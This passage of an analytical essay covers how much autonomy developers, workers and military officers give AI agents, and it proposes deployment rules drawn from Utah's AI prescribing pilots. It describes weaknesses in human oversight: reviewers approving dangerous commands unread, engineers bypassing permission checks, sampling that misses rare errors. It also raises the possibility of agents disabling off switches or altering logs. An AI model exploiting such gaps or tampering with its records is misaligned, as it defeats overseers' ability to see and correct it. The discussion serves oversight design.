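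Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate in other ways, such as by restricting what the agent can reach. Such compensation would be expected if experienced users only supervised differently, not less. Developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions with less scrutiny in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they used significantly more safeguards in none of 110. Users still seem to supervise the direction of the work, but they let most commands through.

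Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were less careful than those who did not. Seventy percent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more freely. Developers who approve freely may see more incidents because they cause some of them.

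All of these findings rely on volunteers' self-reports. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful entries. Agreement with Anthropic's records makes the main findings more credible.

### What workers say they want

Programmers took up agents early, so their habits may be a poor guide to everyone else's. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer. The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do the task completely. On 46.1 percent of tasks, the average rating was above the middle of the scale. The most common reason workers gave for wanting an AI system to do a task was to free up time for more valuable work.

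Because the question assumed that the AI could do the job, any reluctance to automate the other 53.9 percent of tasks should have reasons other than reliability. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over, though both correlations were weak. In art, design and media, they favoured automating only 17.1 percent of tasks. But firm opposition was rare, and only 6 percent of tasks had an average rating of 2 or less out of 5.

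Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Both groups used a five-point scale of how much human involvement a task needs, from none to essential. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5 percent of tasks, the same level on 26.9 percent, and a lower level on about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues treat workers' ratings as how much human involvement workers want, and experts' ratings as how much is technically necessary. But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who took that question literally was making a prediction about the AI, as the experts were. The gap between the two groups' ratings may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what AI can do, which a demonstration could narrow, and partly workers' wish to stay involved regardless. Officers' preference for shared control over weapons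 could likewise reflect their view of what the technology can do, a wish to stay involved, or both.

In recorded interviews, 28 percent of the workers expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 percent did not trust its accuracy, capability or reliability, 23 percent feared for their jobs and 16 percent were concerned that it lacked human qualities. The most common worry was therefore the kind a commander would have, which better performance might remove. The survey ended in May 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the experts' ratings in particular are out of date.

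### What developers say about trust

Software developers use AI more than they trust it. Prashanth Chandrasekar, chief executive of the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that 80 to 85 percent of developers use AI tools or are considering them. Only about 30 percent trust the output, down from about 40 percent a year earlier. His figures appear to come from the site's 2025 survey. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 percent of daily users in that survey trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. Regular use may build trust, but people who trust a tool also have more reason to use it every day.

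Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59 percent of the 1,100 people who answered a smaller survey in April 2026 used agents at work, up from 31 percent in 2025. Sixty-three percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57 to 47 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56 to 44 percent.

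Stack Overflow's 63 percent is compatible with Anthropic's finding that experienced users switch on automatic approval in over 40 percent of sessions. Stack Overflow counted people while Anthropic counted sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of the sessions with automatic approval.

The largest recent survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Our World in Data notes that the question about AI use changed in 2026, which complicates comparison with earlier years, and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to take part.

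How much autonomy developers give an agent depends more on the developer than on the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities for only 2.1 percent. Opinions about military robots, by contrast, depended more on how the robot was used than on the respondent's profession. The most likely reason for this contrast is that testing software and planning it are far more alike than reconnaissance and crowd control. The military comparison also used averages for whole professions, which hide differences between individuals.

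### Managers who want faster adoption

Chandrasekar says companies have adopted AI faster than they have gained confidence in it. Small teams of enthusiasts went first, and companies now find it harder to extend AI to everyone else. His company sells products meant to make business AI more trustworthy, so he has reason to stress the problem. But the April survey also found that engineering managers were less concerned about accuracy and security than software architects or students were. Half of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40 percent of developers. Most respondents were developers, so the figures for executives come from a much smaller group.

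Stack Overflow also reports that leaders think the benefits of agents outweigh their worries about cost, accuracy and security. The war-college officers similarly supported systems they did not fully trust. Both groups approve systems that mostly other people will have to supervise.

Garner Health, an American company, made Claude Code's automatic checks the default for all 550 employees. Since 14 August 2026, they have also been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Any later rise in automatic approval will partly reflect these decisions, much as Patriot crews' use of automatic mode partly reflected the Army's guidance.

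Employees are sometimes less cautious than their managers. Management at the payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic checks because engineers, tired of approving requests, were starting to bypass permissions altogether. Across Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

There is little direct evidence of employees resisting orders to use agents. Chandrasekar describes a gap in confidence, and Stack Overflow compares job titles across many companies, but neither compares one company's instructions with what its staff then did. Shao and colleagues also warn that workers worried about their jobs or surveillance may not answer honestly, so surveys may miss some resistance.

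### The Air Force's plans for agents

Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?*, a Defense One article, that the US Air Force's future plans depend on whether airmen will trust AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Training could change what an operator expects of an agent, but doctrine and permissions mostly determine what the operator may do with it. An airman could therefore trust an agent completely and still lack the authority to use it.

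Speakers at an Air Force conference the same month put more weight on performance. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus, said trust is crucial when a mass of drones leaves an airman only seconds to react (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). The officer in charge worries about running out of interceptors, and Hiatt expects that officer to fire a directed-energy weapon (one that uses a beam instead of a missile) if they know it will stop the drones cheaply and with little collateral damage. He wants people to start the process and then step out of the loop, leaving the rest to the machine.

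Hiatt was describing what he thinks airmen need, and he wants to sell it to them. His example is mostly about whether the weapon will work once fired. An airman might be sure that the beam can bring down a drone and still doubt that the AI can tell an enemy drone from a friendly one. The panellists conceded that building trust is difficult while the industry is still working out its rules for AI. They also argued that the United States must be able to counter enemy agents that operate with less oversight, which is a reason to adopt AI agents but doesn't give an airman reason to expect them to work.

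Defense News reported in July that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, regards simulations and exercises as the key to trust between operators and the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Simulations would let airmen experience an agent's mistakes without the real consequences. They would be less useful for mistakes that the simulation's designers had not anticipated.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

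Some critics think fully autonomous agents should not exist. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a five-level scale of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
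| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including writing and running new code | Nothing |

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At each higher level, people hand over more control to the system.
2. The more control they hand over, the more the system can harm people, for example through errors, leaks of private data or a hijacking by criminals.
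3. A fully autonomous agent can write and run code beyond the limits people set, so it might override their control.
4. Agents with partial autonomy have a better balance of benefits and risks, and full autonomy adds no clear benefit.
5. Nobody should therefore develop fully autonomous agents.

To support the second step, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products and marketing, and assessed how greater autonomy affects 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They accept that some benefits, such as efficiency, can also grow with autonomy. They treat trust as a danger because people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. The experiment with the paid testers supports this claim.

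These critics object to the possible consequences of AI agents, whereas Asaro claims that a machine's decision to kill is illegitimate however well the machine performs. Good test results would probably still not satisfy these critics, because a test can only cover what an agent has done so far, and they worry about code it has not yet written.

The biggest difficulty is deciding which agents Mitchell and colleagues would forbid. Their table appears to put Claude Code at the top level because it writes and runs new code. Under that reading, they would forbid tools that many developers now use daily. But they also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would make an agent confined to one folder without internet access acceptable. That position is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how tight the constraints must be.

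In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They define it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A program that runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous but still fairly harmless if it can only do arithmetic. On this view, the ability to write code does not make an agent fully autonomous, and limiting what an agent can access may reduce the danger as much as supervising it does.

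Anthropic's records of agents that other companies built on its models give this reply some support. The company had Claude rate groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that these are different tasks. Their claim would still hold if the same medical records became less safe once an agent could retrieve them unsupervised, which the ratings do not test.

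Critics of Mitchell and colleagues' argument can also question how much protection a person provides. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. Those people had a second source of evidence and a strong reason to check it, while a developer facing a fiftieth permission request usually has neither. If an automatic check catches more dangerous commands than the developer does, requiring human approval could make the agent less safe.

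Mitchell and colleagues could agree, since a check that people install and can adjust also limits the agent. They ask for some form of human control, including reliable ways to override the system, but not for human approval of every action. Their position is therefore closer to the two conditions for meaningful human control than to Asaro's principle. They would still have to say whether people remain in control when one program supervises another and no person is watching either one.

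### How agents differ from weapons

Most mistakes by agents can be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of 998,481 sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the estimate relies on Claude's own classifications. Even a reversible mistake stays in place until somebody notices it, and only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

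When mistakes can be undone, people can learn by trial and error when to trust an autonomous system. A developer can let an agent work for an hour, test the result and throw it away if it is bad. A commander can't use real attacks to find out when a drone deserves trust. But software is unusually easy to test, and Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as law and medicine, where checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort.

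Many users can also choose their tools, whereas a cadet who distrusts a robot will usually have to deploy with it anyway. In the same survey, 91 percent of developers used at least two agents, and 59 percent did a task themselves when that was faster or easier. This choice makes records of agent use look more favourable, because people who distrust an agent can stop using it and drop out of the data. Users have less choice when an employer picks the agent and its settings.

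The people an agent harms may have had no say in its use. About half of the developers worked with sensitive data, and 32 percent worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. This second group reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. A developer who approves an action that leaks medical records mostly harms the patients, which makes him more like a member of a Patriot crew than like an F-16 pilot, who risks his own life if he relies too much on Auto-GCAS. After months of good results, a developer may know how often an agent wastes a morning's work but almost nothing about how often it exposes someone else's data.

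## Deployment rules for AI agents that fit the evidence

Someone who uses an AI agent every day soon learns how often it wastes their time, but may never learn how often its errors harm other people. Deployment rules are needed mainly for these hidden errors. The findings on pilots, officers and developers, together with the ethicists' arguments, support five rules, though the burden of a rule would often fall on people other than those whose behaviour supports it.

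### Permission by task and stakes

An organisation should decide task by task what an agent may do, and require human approval mainly where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Most of the groups surveyed would probably accept this, since opinions of military robots depended more on the robot's job than on the respondent's profession.

These are only opinions, but the rule also makes supervision easier. If Anthropic's estimate of the share of actions that are irreversible is roughly right, a user asked to approve only those would get about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read each one.

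Utah has applied a similar principle to medicine. The state lets companies test AI products under temporary exemptions from its rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. One company, Doctronic, runs a system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Under its original agreement, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. The office now requires 250 for each group of drugs. This makes sense because success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants.

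Managers who bought an agent because it can do many jobs would object to this rule. So would some developers, who tend to give an agent much the same autonomy whatever the task. The rule takes staff time, since someone has to list the tasks and judge the stakes. That person also has to consider permissions together, because an agent that is allowed to read patients' records and send email can leak the records.

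### Wider autonomy after a record in use

F-16 pilots came to trust automation after seeing good results over time, and many Finnish staff officers wanted AI to be proven reliable before they would depend on it. Both findings support letting an agent work with less supervision only after it has done the same task well under closer supervision.

The company Nolla Health began Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne on 5 October 2026. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the AI can prescribe from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne.

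ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

- **First 100 patients:** two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- **Up to 500 patients:** the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- **After that:** a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

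The state's account is similar, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample in the final stage. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

How much a clean record can prove depends on the number of cases it covers. Suppose the AI makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the errors are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 percent.

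| Reviewed cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | One group of Doctronic's drugs |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's 500th patient |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | The reviews required of Legion Health |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | No Utah pilot |

Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to agree with physicians in over 98 percent of its first 250 cases and over 99 percent of the next 1,000. Nolla's lower threshold is defensible because acne creams are less dangerous than psychiatric drugs, even though its AI starts new treatments.

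At five minutes per case, reviewing 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for a physician. Acne treatment probably doesn't need that much evidence. But an agent that takes 100,000 actions a day on a company's computers may need more, because one serious error per 10,000 actions would still mean ten a day.

### What a clean record leaves out

The bounds in the table assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound after 500 clean cases doubles to 1.2 percent. A second physician helps less if both rely on the same photographs and tend to miss the same things. In the first stage, the physicians should stop the AI's bad prescriptions before patients receive them, so the prescriptions they reject are better evidence of how the AI performs than the absence of serious adverse events, which shows little about it.

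Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure too, because physicians disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review a case agreed with 91 percent of the system's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. Under a 95 percent threshold, Doctronic would fail by the first count and pass by the second. Regulators should decide how to count disagreements before they see any results.

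The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If only 50 of Nolla's first 500 patients had dark skin, a clean record would give an upper bound of about 6 percent for such patients, however good the overall figure looked. Some later users may also try to deceive the system, and a clean record with honest patients doesn't show how it would handle them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that outside testers found potential weaknesses when they used Doctronic's system adversarially, though it thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

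A new model version weakens the inference in a similar way. If an update changes the AI's answer in 2 percent of cases, the old record still covers the other 98 percent. In the worst case, every changed answer is a serious error, and the upper bound on the serious error rate rises from 0.6 to 2.6 percent. The company could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by running its 500 old cases through the new version and having physicians review the ten or so answers that changed. It would still need new evidence for new kinds of patients. Smaller adjustments matter too. Doctronic's physicians called 31 percent of the system's referrals to a human "overly cautious", and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would be reasonable, but the existing record would not cover the added approvals.

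Sampling is a weak safeguard against rare errors. If Nolla's AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made serious errors in 0.5 percent of them, it would make about five a month, and a 10 percent sample would have only about a 40 percent chance of including any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect would catch some of the rest, but not the error of treating a patient whose rash was mistaken for acne and who did not complain.

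Companies and critics object to staged autonomy for opposite reasons. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases, and that the pilot is "just a chance to do it live". If those cases were independent, realistic and free of serious errors, they would be much stronger evidence than the pilot's first 500 patients. But Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its treatment recommendations, so they could still have disagreed with hundreds in 10,000 cases. The number of medically important disagreements would be more useful than either figure.

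The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complains that reviewing every case at first and fewer later is "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping doctors involved, but the argument is still good. The harm builds up over many renewals that each look correct, so a count of errors per case would miss it. The state does limit how many refills a patient may receive before seeing a clinician.

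The main drawbacks are the use of physicians' time and delay. Delay would harm patients if the AI is safe and they would otherwise go untreated, but the size of that harm is unknown. Utah's office said in its status report on Doctronic that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### A named person who can stop the agent

Each agent should have a named person who understands its weaknesses, has time to follow its work and can stop it without asking permission. The best evidence for this rule comes from military accidents such as the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, where the officer in charge had authority over the system but did not understand it. Ethicists have reached a similar conclusion by argument. One of their conditions for meaningful human control is that someone involved understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

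Every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under a human physician's licence. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm its AI causes. Injured patients can therefore hold someone responsible. But once sampling begins, the physician may have seen only one in ten of the prescriptions issued under their name. Sparrow's objection to blaming a commander for a machine's choice applies here too, because it would be unfair to blame a physician for a mistake they had no chance to catch.

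At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 prescriptions takes about 83 hours, and a 10 percent sample takes about 8. A company that names a physician should also state how many hours the physician has for the job. Employees might refuse to be named without that commitment, and managers might object to paying for it. Managers may also dislike unnecessary stoppages, so the named person needs protection from punishment for a false alarm.

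When an agent acts too fast for anyone to stop it in time, an automatic stop is better, with a person deciding when to restart. Utah has a similar rule for autonomous prescribing. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report suspends autonomous prescribing and restores full human review. This still depends on someone noticing the event and the company reporting it.

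### Checks on whether reviewers catch errors

Organisations should regularly plant known errors among the cases that reviewers see and record how many the reviewers catch. The evidence for this rule comes from operators. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, anyone reading the records would have seen only people dutifully approving requests if the dangerous commands had not been included.

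The 3/*n* calculation also works for reviewers. A physician who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14 percent of such errors (3/*n* gives 15 percent because it is slightly off for small numbers). If the physician catches all of 60, the bound is 5 percent. An organisation could use these results to correct its estimate of the agent's error rate, provided the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones.

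Utah's office lists several safeguards for its acne pilot, including independent audits of decision logs and tests of the system's guardrails. These check the software. The office could also check the physicians by planting fictional cases among those they review. This would be easiest when physicians review prescriptions after the fact, because their review can't trigger a prescription for a fictional patient. When physicians approve prescriptions in advance, the company would have to make sure the planted ones never reached a pharmacy.

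If one case in 50 were planted, reviewers would have about 2 percent more work. Many would dislike being tested, especially if they expected managers to use the scores against them. Managers should first respond to a low score by shortening sessions or improving the display, since a skilled reviewer may miss errors because there are too many requests. Managers might also prefer not to know the scores, because evidence that human review doesn't work would make it harder to defend a product that depends on it.

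### Uses barred whatever the performance

Some uses should stay off limits no matter how well an agent performs. Evidence from operators measures performance, so it cannot justify such a rule. Support for the rule comes from ethicists' arguments, such as Asaro's claim that killing requires a considered human decision, and from wide agreement about a few extreme cases, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

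Even someone who rejects Asaro's principle has a practical reason to bar agents from disabling their own off switch or altering the records that reviewers use. The other rules all depend on people being able to see what an agent did and stop it. An agent that could alter its records might appear to have a perfect history because it had deleted the failures.

Utah excludes controlled substances from its prescribing pilots, but says that nothing is excluded forever and that it will ask for more evidence when the risk is higher. This is sensible for medicines, where the worry is about harm, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never make a certain decision. A rule-maker should state whether evidence could lift a ban, because otherwise a company may spend years gathering evidence that could not change the rule.

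Commanders are the most likely to object to an absolute ban, especially if an enemy accepts no such limit. A ban also gives up any lives or money a good agent would have saved. The list of bans should therefore be short, and each ban should have a reason that would still apply if the agent never made a mistake.

### Microsoft's code, Singapore's framework and levels of autonomy

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts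 AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if they can only finish it by working around the rules.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct mostly covers how a model should behave, whereas Utah's agreements cover what a company may do with one. A model that reliably accepted shutdown would make a named person's job easier. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence that its models follow it. Even a well-trained model would need outside limits on its access, just as banks restrict what honest employees can do alone. Some users would also be annoyed if an agent gave up on a task it could have completed by bending a rule. Microsoft may hear this complaint, because it is asking for feedback (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

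Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to restrict each agent's tools, data and autonomy in advance, and to require a person's approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also covers testing, monitoring and user training. This approach is close to granting permission by task and stakes. The framework describes automation bias as a problem for human oversight, so planted errors would fit it well. Because it is voluntary and general, each organisation chooses its own thresholds, whereas Utah publishes numbers that outsiders can criticise.

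Feng, McDonald and Zhang define levels of autonomy by the user's role, and suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" setting the highest level at which an agent may run in a given environment. In their terms, Nolla's physicians begin as approvers and later become something close to observers. A certificate would be most useful if it covered one task and one model version. A single level for a whole agent would be misleading, because a coding agent might safely edit files with only an observer but need an approver before deleting a customer's data.

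### Popularity, fatigue and evasion

Critics of staged autonomy can fairly object that people often accept unsafe systems. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that repeat use is "off the charts", but a patient who likes quick renewals may not know that one was a mistake. Acceptance does matter for a safety device that users can switch off, such as the pilots' collision avoidance software. For an agent that may harm other people, a regulator should count the errors that tested reviewers find and disregard popularity.

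Another objection is that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this. Testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the check's, using both would catch about 90.5 percent, only slightly more than the check alone. Asking for approval less often should help, but it may not be enough if the remaining requests are nearly always harmless. Planting errors among the requests gives reviewers a reason to keep looking and lets an organisation see when human approval has stopped adding much.

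Strict rules can also lead people to evade them, as Gusto's engineers did with permission checks. Companies can avoid strict rules by moving to another jurisdiction. Pavelle says Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's. If one state required 30,000 clean cases and its neighbour required 100, a company would have an obvious reason to start in the neighbouring state.

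A national minimum would limit this, but the federal government has not set one for AI prescribing. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Until someone settles that question, Utah's best leverage is that companies want the exemption. The state can withdraw it at any time, and a company that breaks its agreement is still subject to the usual penalties.

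No regulator can impose the same rules on an armed force and its enemy. Some of the rules would still be worth adopting alone, because a force that tests its reviewers and rechecks each new model version should make fewer mistakes. Requiring a long track record before granting wider autonomy is harder to sustain against an enemy who fields new models every few months. A force could build that record faster through exercises and by running the new model alongside the old one without letting it act. Competition puts the most pressure on absolute bans, because a government that accepts one may have to fight an enemy that does not.
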